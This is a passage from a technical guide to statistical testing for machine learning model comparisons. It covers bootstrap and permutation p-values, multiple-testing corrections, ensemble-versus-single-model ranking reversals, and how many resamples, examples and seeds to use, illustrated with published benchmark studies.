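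*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on plain text with models trained on text with its grammatical structure marked. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, a model trained on plain text scored 58.17% (interval 55.49 to 60.93) and one trained on marked text scored 63.38% (60.69 to 66.06). The intervals overlap slightly, but the paired difference is 5.21 points, with an interval from 2.29 to 8.13 and p < 0.001.

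Even a paired interval that includes zero does not show that two models are equal. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as assistants for transit kiosks, compared a small model before and after fine-tuning. On 238 held-out cases the gain was 1.97 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 4.16. On the full set of 955 cases it was 1.72 points, with an interval from 0.72 to 2.74. The estimated gain was smaller on the full set, but with four times as many cases the interval was about half as wide and excluded zero. To argue that two models are practically equal, a researcher needs an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that would matter.

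### Two ways to count resampled differences

The resampled differences can give a p-value in two ways. Suppose δ̂ is positive.

The simpler way is to count how often the resampled difference falls on the wrong side of zero:

p = (number of δ* ≤ 0) / B

This matches the percentile interval. If fewer than 2.5% of the differences are at or below zero, the lower limit of the 95% interval is above zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines its paired bootstrap test by whether the percentile interval excludes zero.

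The alternative is to centre the differences at zero first. The resampled differences vary around δ̂, whereas a p-value concerns what would happen if the true difference were zero. Subtracting δ̂ from each of them moves the distribution to zero and keeps its shape. The p-value is then the share of centred values at least as large as the observed difference:

p = (number of δ* − δ̂ ≥ δ̂) / B

*evalci* implements this version as a "null-shifted" bootstrap. This bootstrap matches the basic interval, whose lower limit is above zero when fewer than 2.5% of the δ* values are at least 2δ̂.

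If the resampled differences are symmetric around δ̂, they are as likely to fall below 0 as above 2δ̂, so the two methods agree. In the example with 10,000 images, both give a p-value of about 0.004. They disagree when the distribution is skewed or when, as can happen with resampled ensembles, it isn't centred on δ̂.

Suppose a test set has 100 examples, A alone is right on five of them, and B alone is right on none. The number of wins for A in a resample follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 0.05. It is zero in 0.6% of resamples and ten or more in 2.8%. The first method therefore gives p = 0.006 and the second p = 0.028.

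The first p-value is too small here. The data contain no wins for B, so no resample can contain one, but B would win as often as A if the models were equally accurate. The centred p-value is closer to the 0.031 from the exact test described below. Centring is not always better, since the percentile interval did better than the basic one in the earlier comparison for the mean of strongly skewed data. If the two p-values lead to different conclusions, the sample is too small or too skewed to rely on either.

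Sellam and colleagues define the p-value as the share of resampled differences strictly below zero. In the case with 100 examples, this gives a p-value of exactly 0, because the lowest resampled differences are zero. Including these ties in the share avoids this.

### One-sided and two-sided p-values

The p-values above are one-sided because they test only whether A is better. A two-sided test also allows for B being better. For the first method, the two-sided p-value is twice the share of resamples with δ* ≤ 0 or twice the share with δ* ≥ 0, whichever is smaller, capped at 1. For the centred method, it is the share of resamples with |δ* − δ̂| ≥ |δ̂|. In the example with 10,000 images, both are about 0.008.

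A one-sided test is valid if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results. Choosing it afterwards doubles the false positive rate, since one model or the other will usually be ahead by chance. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) ranks models by score and then counts how often the lower-ranked model wins in a resample. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) likewise computes one-sided p-values "in the direction of the observed effect". Choosing the direction this way would give two equally good models p < 0.05 in about 10% of studies.

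### Adding one to the count

If none of 1,000 resampled differences falls on the wrong side, the simple share is p = 0, which would mean that chance could never produce the result. The usual correction is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

where b is the number of resamples that count against the finding. The smallest possible value is then 1/1,001.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain the correction for tests that simulate data under the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the observed statistic is one more draw from the same distribution as the B simulated ones, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. The probability that b or fewer simulated values exceed it is therefore exactly (b + 1)/(B + 1). Using b/B as the p-value instead produces too many false positives. With 20 simulations and a threshold of 0.05, the false positive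 rate is 2/21, or 9.5%.

With 1,000 simulations the rate is only 5.1%, which hardly matters for one test but can matter a great deal for many. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can raise.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) interprets the added one as counting the original, unpermuted data. If the list of permutations already includes that data, the ordinary share is correct without adding one.

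The correction is inexact for the bootstrap, because the resamples only approximate what would happen under the null hypothesis, but it still prevents a p-value of zero. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* applies the correction to its paired bootstrap.

### The sign-flip permutation test

A permutation test creates data under the null hypothesis directly. If the models are interchangeable on every example, swapping their results on an example only changes the sign of that example's difference. The test randomly flips the signs of the per-example differences, averages the differences, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one, with the add-one correction. For metrics that are not averages, such as F1, the test randomly swaps the two models' predictions and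 recomputes the metric.

When answers are scored right or wrong, only the examples where the two models' scores differ affect the test, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of those examples. If there are five and all favour A, the one-sided p-value is 1/2⁵ ≈ 0.031 and the two-sided p-value is 0.0625. If there are 350 and 200 favour A, the two-sided p-value is about 0.009, close to the bootstrap's 0.008.

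Wang shows why the results are so close for large samples. Let W_A and W_B be the numbers of examples that only A or only B gets right. The variance of W_A − W_B is W_A + W_B under random sign flips, and W_A + W_B − (W_A − W_B)²/n under the bootstrap. In the example, the two variances are 350 and 349.75.

The bootstrap tests whether the mean difference is zero and needs a fairly large sample. The sign-flip test is exact for any sample size but assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero under the null hypothesis. This assumption fails if, for example, model A has slightly lower errors on most examples and much higher errors on a few, with an average difference of zero.

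For accuracy, the symmetry assumption holds whenever the two models are equally accurate, because the difference on each example is −1, 0 or 1, and −1 and 1 must then be equally likely. The assumption matters for graded scores on small samples, but with thousands of independent examples even considerable skewness does little harm.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* compared several tests on simulated right-or-wrong data, with sample sizes chosen to detect a real difference 80% of the time. The paired bootstrap and two versions of McNemar's test, which also uses only the items where the models disagree, had a median detection rate of 79%. The exact version of McNemar's test was about three points more conservative. For accuracy scores, the choice between these tests therefore matters much less than pairing.

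### What to redraw for single models and ensembles

The researcher also has to decide what varies between one resample and the next. Each choice answers a different question.

| Redrawn | Question about A and B |
|---|---|
| Examples only | Is this trained model or ensemble better than that one on new examples? |
| Seeds only | Does method A produce better single models on average, on this test set? |
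| Seeds and examples | Does method A produce better single models on average, on new examples? |
| Ensemble members and examples | Does method A produce better ensembles of this size, on new examples? |

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* trained ten models per method, averaged their scores and resampled only the examples. Its p-values therefore apply only to those models, although its conclusions are about methods of generating training text.

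When both results are ensembles, the simplest choice is again to store each ensemble's averaged predictions and redraw only examples. This compares two finished ensembles. Redrawing members as well is meant to compare typical ensembles, but it introduces the duplicate models described in the previous section. For squared error, duplicates raise each ensemble's error by one K-th of what it gained from averaging. The difference between the ensembles therefore shifts by

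(gain of A − gain of B) / K

The shift cancels if both ensembles gain equally from averaging. Otherwise, it makes the one that gains more look worse by comparison, and can reverse their ranking. Suppose K = 5, ensemble A has an error of 2.8 and its members average 6.8, while ensemble B has an error of 3.2 and its members average 4.2. A is better by 0.4. The gains are 4 and 1, so resampling raises the average errors by 0.8 and 0.2, to 3.6 and 3.4, and B appears better by 0.2. A p-value based on the share of differences on the wrong side of zero would then favour the wrong ensemble.

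Centring the resampled differences at their own mean, instead of at δ̂, removes this shift but not the extra spread that duplicates cause. A researcher who has trained several separate ensembles per method can avoid both problems by resampling whole ensembles.

Examples can always be paired if both models were tested on them, but seeds can be paired only if sharing a seed makes the two results more alike. Sellam and colleagues recommend a paired design when both models start from the same pretrained model, as when each of 25 models is modified and compared with its original. Each resample then uses the same seeds and examples for both. If the models have different architectures, the same seed gives them unrelated initial weights, so the seeds should be drawn separately for each method while the examples remain shared. Drawing them separately treats the two seed effects as independent, which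 is conservative unless they are negatively correlated.

When only one run of the baseline exists, such as a published model, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the new method and reporting where the baseline's score falls relative to it. This comparison does not show how much the baseline's score would vary across retraining runs.

### Gender bias in the MultiBERTs

Sellam and colleagues applied these designs to gender bias in systems that identify which person a pronoun refers to. Their test sentences cover 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the system's preference for male or female pronouns and each occupation's share of men and women in US labour statistics. A score of zero means the system does not follow the statistics.

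They tried to reduce the bias by training on text with randomly swapped pronouns. In one version, they trained each of the 25 MultiBERTs on this text for 50,000 additional steps. The design was paired because each modified model could be compared with its original. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a difference of −0.162, with a p-value of 0.001 from 1,000 resamples. This p-value corresponds to one resample with a difference on the opposite side of zero, so the add-one correction would give 0.002.

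Pairing by seed was useful because the models varied so much. Correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 for the original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 for the modified ones. The ranges overlap, but most individual models improved.

In the other version, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text and compared them with the 25 models that had received only the additional training. The two groups had no seeds in common, so the design was unpaired. The table shows the results for three ways of resampling. The last column is calculated from the reported p-values, assuming that the resampled differences are roughly normal.

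| Redrawn | Difference in correlation | p-value | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 | 0.057 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 | 0.041 |

The estimated difference is almost the same in each row, but the p-values range from clearly significant to clearly nonsignificant. The p-value of 0.005 is for the claim that training from scratch reduces bias on average for these 60 occupations. It does not support the same claim about occupations in general, which has a p-value of 0.132. These p-values are one-sided, and doubling them gives 0.264, 0.010 and 0.106.

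Training from scratch may still have an additional benefit despite the p-value of 0.132. The implied 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.05, so it includes both a slight increase in bias and a further reduction as large as the one from the additional training. The p-values of 0.001 and 0.132 also don't show how much pairing helped, because they come from different comparisons with different effects.

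### A protocol that cannot find an improvement

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a test for small improvements when researchers can do only a few training runs. They train the baseline and the new variant with the same three seeds and compute the difference in accuracy for each seed. The variant counts as significantly better only if a BCa interval for the mean difference lies above zero and a two-sided sign-flip test gives p < 0.05.

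Du tried the protocol on two image tasks and one text task, using training changes expected to add about 0.5 to 2 points. No improvement was significant under the protocol, but two were under an unpaired t-test, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.003. Du concludes that the protocol helps guard against exaggerated claims.

However, the protocol could not have produced a significant result. Three differences have 2³ = 8 patterns of signs. If all three differences are positive, only the all-positive and all-negative patterns give a mean at least as extreme as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. It cannot be lower, even for an improvement of 50 points. Some of Du's p-values are 0.24, but only because the study draws patterns at random instead of listing all eight.

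Du attributes the result to the small number of differences and the strict rule, and expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds. Five seeds are still too few, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. With six seeds the smallest is 0.031, which requires all six differences to have the same sign.

The study also includes two "no-improvement" experiments meant to measure false positives. In both, the baseline and the variant used the same training procedure and the same seeds, so all differences were exactly 0.00 and no test could produce a false positive. A proper check would repeatedly train the same procedure with different seeds in the two groups and count how often the test finds a difference.

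Without such a check, we cannot conclude from the experiments that the t-test was too optimistic, because the improvements it found may be real. In five of the six comparisons with a changed procedure, the variant did better with all three seeds. That would be unlikely if none of the changes had any effect, even allowing for baseline runs shared between comparisons.

It would be too lenient to drop the sign-flip test and require only that the interval lie above zero, an option Du mentions but rejects. An average of three resampled differences can't be lower than the smallest of the original three, so the interval lies above zero whenever all three are positive. If positive and negative differences are equally likely, the interval lies above zero by chance in at least one study in eight.

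### Many comparisons at once

A p-value threshold of 0.05 limits the probability of a false positive to 5% for a single test. With 33 independent tests and no real differences, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³³, or 82%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The lower threshold also causes the tests to miss more real differences.

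Wang and colleagues' study of grammatical language models reports 33 two-sided p-values, from three comparisons on each of 11 tasks. Thirteen are below 0.05, compared with one or two expected by chance, but only six are below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/33 = 0.0015. The study describes the tests as exploratory and uncorrected, but its main text calls one model "significantly better" on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, based on p = 0.014, which is above the Bonferroni threshold.

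*Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* leaves readers to correct for multiple testing. It suggests a threshold of 0.0017 for its roughly 30 tests and notes that a p-value of 0.0013 would still pass. But its p-values are one-sided, with the direction chosen from the data, so they need to be doubled. Doubling 0.0013 gives 0.0026, which is above the threshold.

The Bonferroni correction also works for intervals. Longjohn and colleagues compared the top three models on an image benchmark in pairs. With three comparisons, each interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/3, or 98.3%, instead of 95%. The interval for the difference between the top two models ran from −0.1 to 0.8 points, while both were clearly better than the third. Because Longjohn and colleagues had only the published accuracies, they had to simulate the individual answers and could not measure how strongly the models' errors were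 correlated. With the real answers, a paired interval might have been narrow enough to separate the top two.

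## Errors from averaging predictions across seeds before comparing models

A researcher who has trained two methods with five seeds each can average each method's predictions across seeds and run one paired test on the two ensembles. This is simpler than comparing many single-model scores, and the averaged predictions usually score better than those of a single model. However, the result applies to these two ensembles and may not hold for single models or for the training procedures that produced them.

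### The worse model can make the better ensemble

Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies between seeds, so it helps some models more than others. Suppose model A has b² = 4 and v = 1, while model B has b² = 2 and v = 4. The formula b² + v/m then gives these expected squared errors:

| Members | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | A |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | B |
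| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | B |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 2.0 | B |

A single run of model A is better on average than a single run of model B, but ensembles of B are better once they have two or more members. Averaging helps B more because most of its error comes from disagreement between seeds, while most of A's error is the same in every run.

The two errors are equal when

m = (v_B − v_A) / (b²_A − b²_B)

which is 3/2 here. In general, the ranking reverses at some ensemble size if the model with the higher single-model error has the lower b². A larger test set would not settle which ranking is right, because both are. With enough test examples, a comparison of single models would favour A and a comparison of ensembles would favour B, each with a p-value close to zero.

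### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Accuracy can reverse in the same way. Suppose five runs vote on items with two possible answers, and each run has an independent 60% chance of being right on every item. The vote is right when at least three runs are right, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

If five runs each get 60% of the items right and their errors are independent, majority voting raises accuracy to 68.3%. If the runs all get the same 60% right, voting leaves accuracy at 60%. A rival method whose runs all get the same 65% right would beat the method with independent errors by five points as a single model but lose to it by 3.3 points as an ensemble.

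Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose every run gets a third of the items right and has an independent 40% chance on each of the others. A single run is still 60% accurate, but a vote of five runs gets only 31.7% of the other items right, which lowers overall accuracy to 54.5%. A single-model accuracy of 60% can therefore occur with an ensemble accuracy of 68.3%, 60% or 54.5%.

In real runs, errors from different seeds are partly correlated. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds each and measured how often two runs were both right on the same item. On WiC, a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, RoBERTa-large had a mean accuracy of 68.6%, and two runs were both right on 58.8% of the items. That rate is about halfway between the 0.686², or about 47%, expected if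 errors were independent and the 68.6% expected if they were identical.

Llama3.2-3B's mean accuracy, 68.7%, was almost the same as RoBERTa-large's, but two of its runs were both right on 61.6% of the items, about two thirds of the way from independent to identical errors. Voting can therefore change the result more for RoBERTa-large. Agreement between pairs of runs does not determine whether voting raises or lowers accuracy. In the example where voting lowers accuracy to 54.5%, two runs are both right on 44% of the items, only a third of the way from independent to identical errors.

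### Two rankings of the same insurance models

Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, reports both kinds of score for models that predict the number of claims on motor insurance policies. The full training set has about four million records. Richman trained each model with five seeds and measured Poisson deviance, an error measure for counts for which lower values are better. These are four of the results with the full training set:

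| Model | Mean of five single models | Ensemble of five | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabM | 0.29003 | 0.28984 | 0.00019 |
| Transformer+TabM | 0.29065 | 0.29056 | 0.00009 |
| TokenMoE+SSL | 0.29114 | 0.29036 | 0.00078 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.29118 | 0.29058 | 0.00060 |

TabM is best in both columns, but the second-best model differs between them. Among single models, Transformer+TabM beats TokenMoE+SSL, a transformer with an additional self-supervised training task, by 0.00049, which is large compared with the standard deviations between seeds (0.00006 and 0.00012). Among ensembles, TokenMoE+SSL beats Transformer+TabM by 0.00020.

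TabM's design is a likely explanation. It combines several lightweight submodels in one network and averages their outputs, so a single run already gets some of the benefit that the other models get only from averaging over seeds. Richman notes that this is only part of the reason for TabM's low error, since its single runs also improve unusually quickly with more data.

A second reversal appears with half the training data. TabM's ensemble beat Transformer+TabM's by 0.00004, but Transformer+TabM did better in all five pairs of single runs, by 0.00027 on average. Resampling the five differences gives a 95% interval of 0.00005 to 0.00057. Richman therefore warns against reading much into TabM's narrow lead here.

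Averaging can also change the size of a difference without changing its direction. With 5% of the training data, the best model's advantage over the runner-up was 0.00258 for single models and 0.00039 for ensembles. Using the ensemble result as an estimate for single models would underestimate the difference by a factor of more than six.

Richman's intervals come from resampling only the seeds, not the insurance policies. They support the claim that the single-model ranking is stable under retraining, but they can't show whether an ensemble difference of 0.00020 would persist on new policies.

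### A pneumonia benchmark without a reversal

Averaging predictions across seeds often leaves the ranking of models unchanged. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) compares image classifiers that detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. For six pretrained networks, it also averages the predicted probabilities over the three seeds already trained. It scores the models by average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

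| Network | Mean of three single models | Change from averaging | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.9834 | +0.0031 | 0.9865 |
| Swin-T | 0.9750 | +0.0048 | 0.9798 |
| VGG-16 | 0.9660 | −0.0010 | 0.9650 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.9599 | +0.0032 | 0.9631 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.9305 | +0.0143 | 0.9448 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.9213 | +0.0131 | 0.9344 |

The order is the same for single models and ensembles. Averaging changed the scores of the top four networks by between −0.0010 and +0.0048, and the two weakest networks gained most. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 came closest to switching order, with their difference shrinking from 0.0061 to 0.0019.

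This is a fairly easy test, because the scores of most adjacent models in the table differed by more than averaging could change them. The comparison also omits two of the study's eight pretrained networks, ConvNeXt-T and DenseNet-121, both of which had single-model scores close to those of other networks. The official test set has only 618 images after duplicates are removed, and Vangala and colleagues consider most differences between the pretrained networks too small to detect with it.

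### Ensembles of unequal size

Comparing an ensemble of one model with a single run of another mixes the effect of the model with the effect of averaging. In the example with b² = 2 and v = 4, an ensemble of five has an expected error of 2.8 and a single run has 6.0, although both come from the same training procedure. A paper that presented the ensemble as a new model could therefore report an error reduction of more than half that came entirely from averaging.

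Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) give real examples of such differences in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*. They repeatedly retrained published systems for finding cancer in medical scans. For prostate cancer, ensembles of five models had a mean AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.873 for their members. The average precision for locating individual tumours was 0.593 for ensembles and 0.517 for members. As in *SpiderNets*, some of the gain comes from cross-validation, because each member trained on a different four fifths of the data.

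Comparing a small ensemble with a large one causes the same problem. *Enhanced accuracy through ensembling of randomly initialized auto-regressive models for time-dependent PDEs* (2025) averages neural networks that simulate physical processes. On a simulated chemical reaction, increasing the ensemble from two to eight members reduced the mean absolute error by 28%. A method averaged over eight seeds could therefore appear far better than an identical method averaged over two.

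Unequal ensemble sizes can also make it impossible to explain why a ranking of models reversed. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) found such a reversal between two evaluation protocols. The protocols differed in ensemble size, training data and amount of optimisation, so the study does not attribute the reversal to any one of them.

A related mistake is to count the ensemble's result as another seed when it is stored beside the single-model results. *Representable but Unlearned* calls such a row "an aggregate, not an extra seed". In the first section's example, the five accuracies have a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.31 points. Adding the ensemble's 91.5% as a sixth value would raise the mean to 90.4% and nearly double the standard deviation, to 0.60 points, and neither number would describe single models or ensembles.

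Comparing an ensemble with the best of several seeds is also unfair. In the study of physical simulations, the ensembles' error was on average 15% lower than the best single model's. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a much smaller difference, because single runs varied so much that the best of them sometimes matched or beat the ensemble. If a researcher selects the best run by its test score, part of that run's advantage is luck.

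Even without ensembles, a ranking can depend on whether it uses the average or the best result. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and drew ten sets of images from each trained model. Ranking the 25 models by their average, best or worst image quality gave three different orders.

The simplest remedy is to use the same number of members for both methods. If one method has ten trained models and the other has five, the researcher can average the scores of all 252 five-member subsets of the ten, as described above for larger pools.

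Comparing an ensemble with a single model can be fair when computation is taken into account. In Richman's results, the ensemble of five feed-forward networks has a deviance of 0.29058, slightly better than the 0.29065 of an average Transformer+TabM run. The feed-forward network is still not the better model, since it loses when both are single models and, very narrowly, when both are ensembles. But one pass through the training data takes about 85 times as much computation for a single Transformer+TabM as for all five feed-forward networks together. The comparison is therefore useful to someone with limited computing power, provided it is clearly labeled as an ensemble against a single model.

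### Significant differences between identical methods

A paired bootstrap on averaged predictions compares two particular ensembles, but researchers often use its p-value to claim that one training method is better than another.

Bosma and colleagues measured how often a paired bootstrap test wrongly indicates that one training method is better than another. They retrained systems for detecting prostate cancer and pancreatic cancer seven times each, and a system for assessing lung nodules ten times. Each training run produced a full ensemble of five or twenty models. They then tested ensembles from the same training procedure against each other, so every significant difference was a false positive.

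The p-value was below 0.05 in 26 of 174 comparisons (15%), three times the nominal rate, and below 0.001 in three (1.7%). For single models, it was below 0.05 in 16% of 22,180 comparisons.

These p-values are one-sided, and the 174 comparisons include each pair twice, once in each direction. In 26 of the 87 distinct pairs (30%), one ensemble appeared significantly better than the other. A valid one-sided test run in both directions would give 10%.

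The exact figures are uncertain because the 87 pairs come from only 24 ensembles. Bosma and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9.6 to 20.2% for the 15% rate, but their formula treats the 174 comparisons as independent, so the interval should be wider.

The variance model from the section on single-model intervals shows where the false positives come from. Count each ensemble as one model. When two ensembles come from the same procedure, the example effects cancel in the difference between their scores, which has variance

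2σ_a² + 2σ_e²/n

Resampling the examples captures only the second term. If R = nσ_a²/σ_e² is the ratio of the two terms, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level has a false positive rate of about

Φ( −1.645 / √(1 + R) )

The formula gives 5% when R = 0 and 15% when R is about 1.5. It is only approximate for the cancer systems, because AUC is not an average over examples, but it suggests that the variance from real differences in quality between retrained ensembles was about 1.5 times the variance from sampling patients.

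R is proportional to n, so a larger test set makes the problem worse. With four times as many patients, R would rise to 6 and the false positive rate to 27%. The test would more often detect the real difference between the two particular ensembles, and the researcher would more often mistake it for a difference between methods.

The formula also suggests why ensembles do no better than single models here. Averaging makes retrained ensembles more alike in overall quality, which reduces σ_a², and makes them agree more on individual examples, which reduces σ_e². If both shrink by a similar factor, R and the false positive rate barely change.

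Bosma and colleagues recommend testing the methods themselves with a permutation test on the scores of separately trained ensembles. In 30,000 simulated comparisons between identical methods, with ten runs per method, 4.7% had p < 0.05. Training the ensembles takes a lot of computing time. One ensemble of five for the prostate or pancreas task took about 180 hours on a graphics card, so ten ensembles for each of two methods would take 3,600 hours.

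Retraining could also change the results of competitions. Bosma and colleagues simulated a public contest in prostate cancer detection, assuming that every entry varied between training runs as much as their own system did. The current winner came first in only 38% of the simulations.

### The best of 50 seeds

Åkesson, Töger and Heiberg (2024), in *Random effects during training*, studied single models with many more seeds. They trained nnU-Net, an image-segmentation program, to outline brain tumours, the hippocampus and the heart in scans, using 50 seeds for each task. They scored each scan with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines from 0 to 1. Then they tested whether the seed with the highest mean score was significantly better than each of the others.

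On a fixed test set, the best seed significantly outperformed 0 to 76% of the other seeds, depending on the task. With five-fold cross-validation, the range was 10 to 38%. Åkesson and colleagues conclude that a significant difference is a weak and unreliable sign that one learning algorithm is better than another.

One side of each comparison was the best of 50 seeds, so these percentages are not false positive rates for two randomly chosen seeds. Selection alone can make many comparisons significant. If all 50 seeds were equally good on unlimited data and their test scores varied normally and independently, the best would score about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. A two-sided paired test requires a difference of 1.96 × √2, or 2.77 standard deviations, so the best seed would significantly beat any seed more than about 0.5 standard deviations below the mean, which is about 30% of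 the others.

The cross-validation results are therefore compatible with seeds of equal quality, but the 76% figure is hard to explain unless some seeds really are better than others. The distinction hardly matters for a researcher who reports the best of many runs, since either selection or an unusually good seed can make an unchanged method look significantly better.

### Averaging scores instead of predictions

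Averaging each example's score over seeds looks similar to averaging predictions but keeps the single-model question. The researcher first scores every model on every example and then averages the scores for each example. If xᵢₖ is the score of model k on example i, then

(1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/K) Σₖ xᵢₖ ] = (1/K) Σₖ [ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢₖ ]

The left side averages over seeds first, and the right side averages over examples first. Both give the single-model result, so averaging over seeds first cannot reverse the single-model ranking.

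The identity holds only for metrics that are averages over examples. For AUC or F1, the researcher has to score each model on every resample and average the results, as in the Multi-Bootstrap.

Liu and Xu (2026, *Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation...*) used per-example averaging to compare a new model for outlining skin lesions with older ones. They trained the new model and its two strongest competitors with three seeds each, averaged each test image's Dice score over the seeds, and resampled the 400 images 10,000 times. The new model scored 0.0010 higher than U-Net (95% interval −0.0054 to 0.0070) and 0.0005 higher than Att-UNet (95% interval −0.0055 to 0.0062).

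The ranking of the models also varied between seeds. With one seed the new model scored below both competitors, and with another it scored below Att-UNet. Liu and Xu therefore do not claim a significant improvement over either competitor.

Their intervals still treat the three seeds as fixed, but this makes little difference here. The interval for U-Net implies a standard error of about 0.0032 from sampling images. The standard deviations between seeds are at most 0.0011, which adds a standard error of at most 0.0009 for the difference between two means of three seeds. Including both sources would widen the interval by about 4%. The same omission would be serious in the cancer study, where retraining mattered more than the choice of patients. Resampling the seeds as well as the examples would correct it.

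Treating every seed's scores as separate observations instead would make the interval too narrow, as the earlier comparison of resampling schemes showed. *MGT–UNet*, a study of breast ultrasound images, avoids this error by using repeated training runs only to measure reproducibility, not as independent observations in its significance test.

### When to compare ensembles

Averaging predictions first is correct when people will use the ensemble. An insurer that plans to set prices with the average of five networks should choose between Richman's models by their ensemble scores, and would be right to prefer TokenMoE+SSL to Transformer+TabM. *We need to talk about random seeds* likewise lists building an ensemble among the safe uses of seeds.

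Ensemble scores can be worth measuring even if the single-model ranking seems clear. *Posterior Inference of Hamiltonian Parameters from RIXS Spectroscopy* (2026) uses neural networks to infer properties of materials, with uncertainty ranges, from X-ray measurements. The study chose a network design from single-model results but planned to use an ensemble, so it also compared ensembles of five networks for each of three designs. One measure was the gap between the ranges' coverage and the correct coverage. Averaging changed this gap from 0.060 to 0.054 for the chosen design, from 0.012 to 0.014 for a second and from 0.077 to 0.078 for the third. The order of the designs did not change, and the chosen design still gave much narrower ranges than the other two.

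The right test then depends on whether anyone will retrain the ensemble. If a hospital installs one finished ensemble, resampling the patients is enough, and Bosma and colleagues agree that the stability of the training method doesn't matter in this case. If the hospital will retrain every year, or if a paper recommends the method to others, the comparison should include several separately trained ensembles per method.

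Some applications cannot use ensembles. Bosma and colleagues mention radiotherapy planning and real-time tracking, where running five to twenty models on each scan may take too long. Developers of such systems should compare single models, even if they have trained with enough seeds to build an ensemble.

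## How many resamples, test examples and seeds to use

"Sample size" in a bootstrap analysis can mean the number of resamples B, the number of rows in each resample, the number of test examples n, or the number of seeds K. Only more test examples or seeds add evidence about the models, because the other two are settings in the analysis code.

### Resamples reduce only simulation error

The lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) distinguish two errors in a bootstrap result. Statistical error arises because the test set is not a perfect copy of the population, and only more data can reduce it. Simulation error arises because the computer draws B random resamples instead of using every possible one, and it shrinks towards zero as B grows.

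For a p-value, the simulation error follows from the binomial distribution. If all possible resamples together would give the value p, the share among B random ones has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/B)

At p = 0.05, the standard error of a bootstrap p-value due to resampling is 0.007 for B = 1,000 resamples and 0.002 for B = 10,000. Two researchers who analyse the same predictions with 1,000 resamples each could therefore easily report 0.043 and 0.057, and only one would call the difference significant. Small p-values need more resamples because the error is larger relative to the value. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0015 for 33 tests, even 10,000 resamples leave a standard error of 0.0004, about a quarter of the p-value.

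The limits of a percentile interval need more resamples than a standard error does. The bootstrap standard error, se, uses all B resampled scores, whereas a percentile limit depends mainly on the scores in one tail. With B = 1,000, only 25 scores lie below the 2.5th percentile. If the resampled scores are roughly normal, the simulation error of se is se/√(2B). The limits of a normal interval lie 1.96 se from its center, so their simulation error is 1.96 times as large, or 1.39 se/√B. The simulation error of the lower percentile limit is √(0.025 × 0.975/B) divided by the density of the resampled scores at that point. For a normal curve, this equals 2.67 se/√B. The percentile interval therefore needs (2.67/1.39)², or about 3.7, times as many resamples to match the precision of the normal interval.

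The table applies these formulas to the ensemble with 91.5% accuracy on 10,000 images, whose standard error is 0.28 points.

| B | Error of a p-value of 0.05 | Error of a normal limit (points) | Error of a percentile limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

Hesterberg sets a stricter standard than most textbooks. A limit meant to cut off 2.5% of the resampled values should have a 95% probability of cutting off between 2.25% and 2.75%. This takes about 15,000 resamples for a percentile interval and 5,000 for an interval built from the standard error. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline. BCa limits are even noisier. In the earlier example with 95 of 100 correct answers, the lower limit was at the 0.8th percentile, where the simulation error on a normal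 curve is about 1.5 times as large as at the 2.5th. The correction z₀ also comes from the same resamples, which adds more noise.

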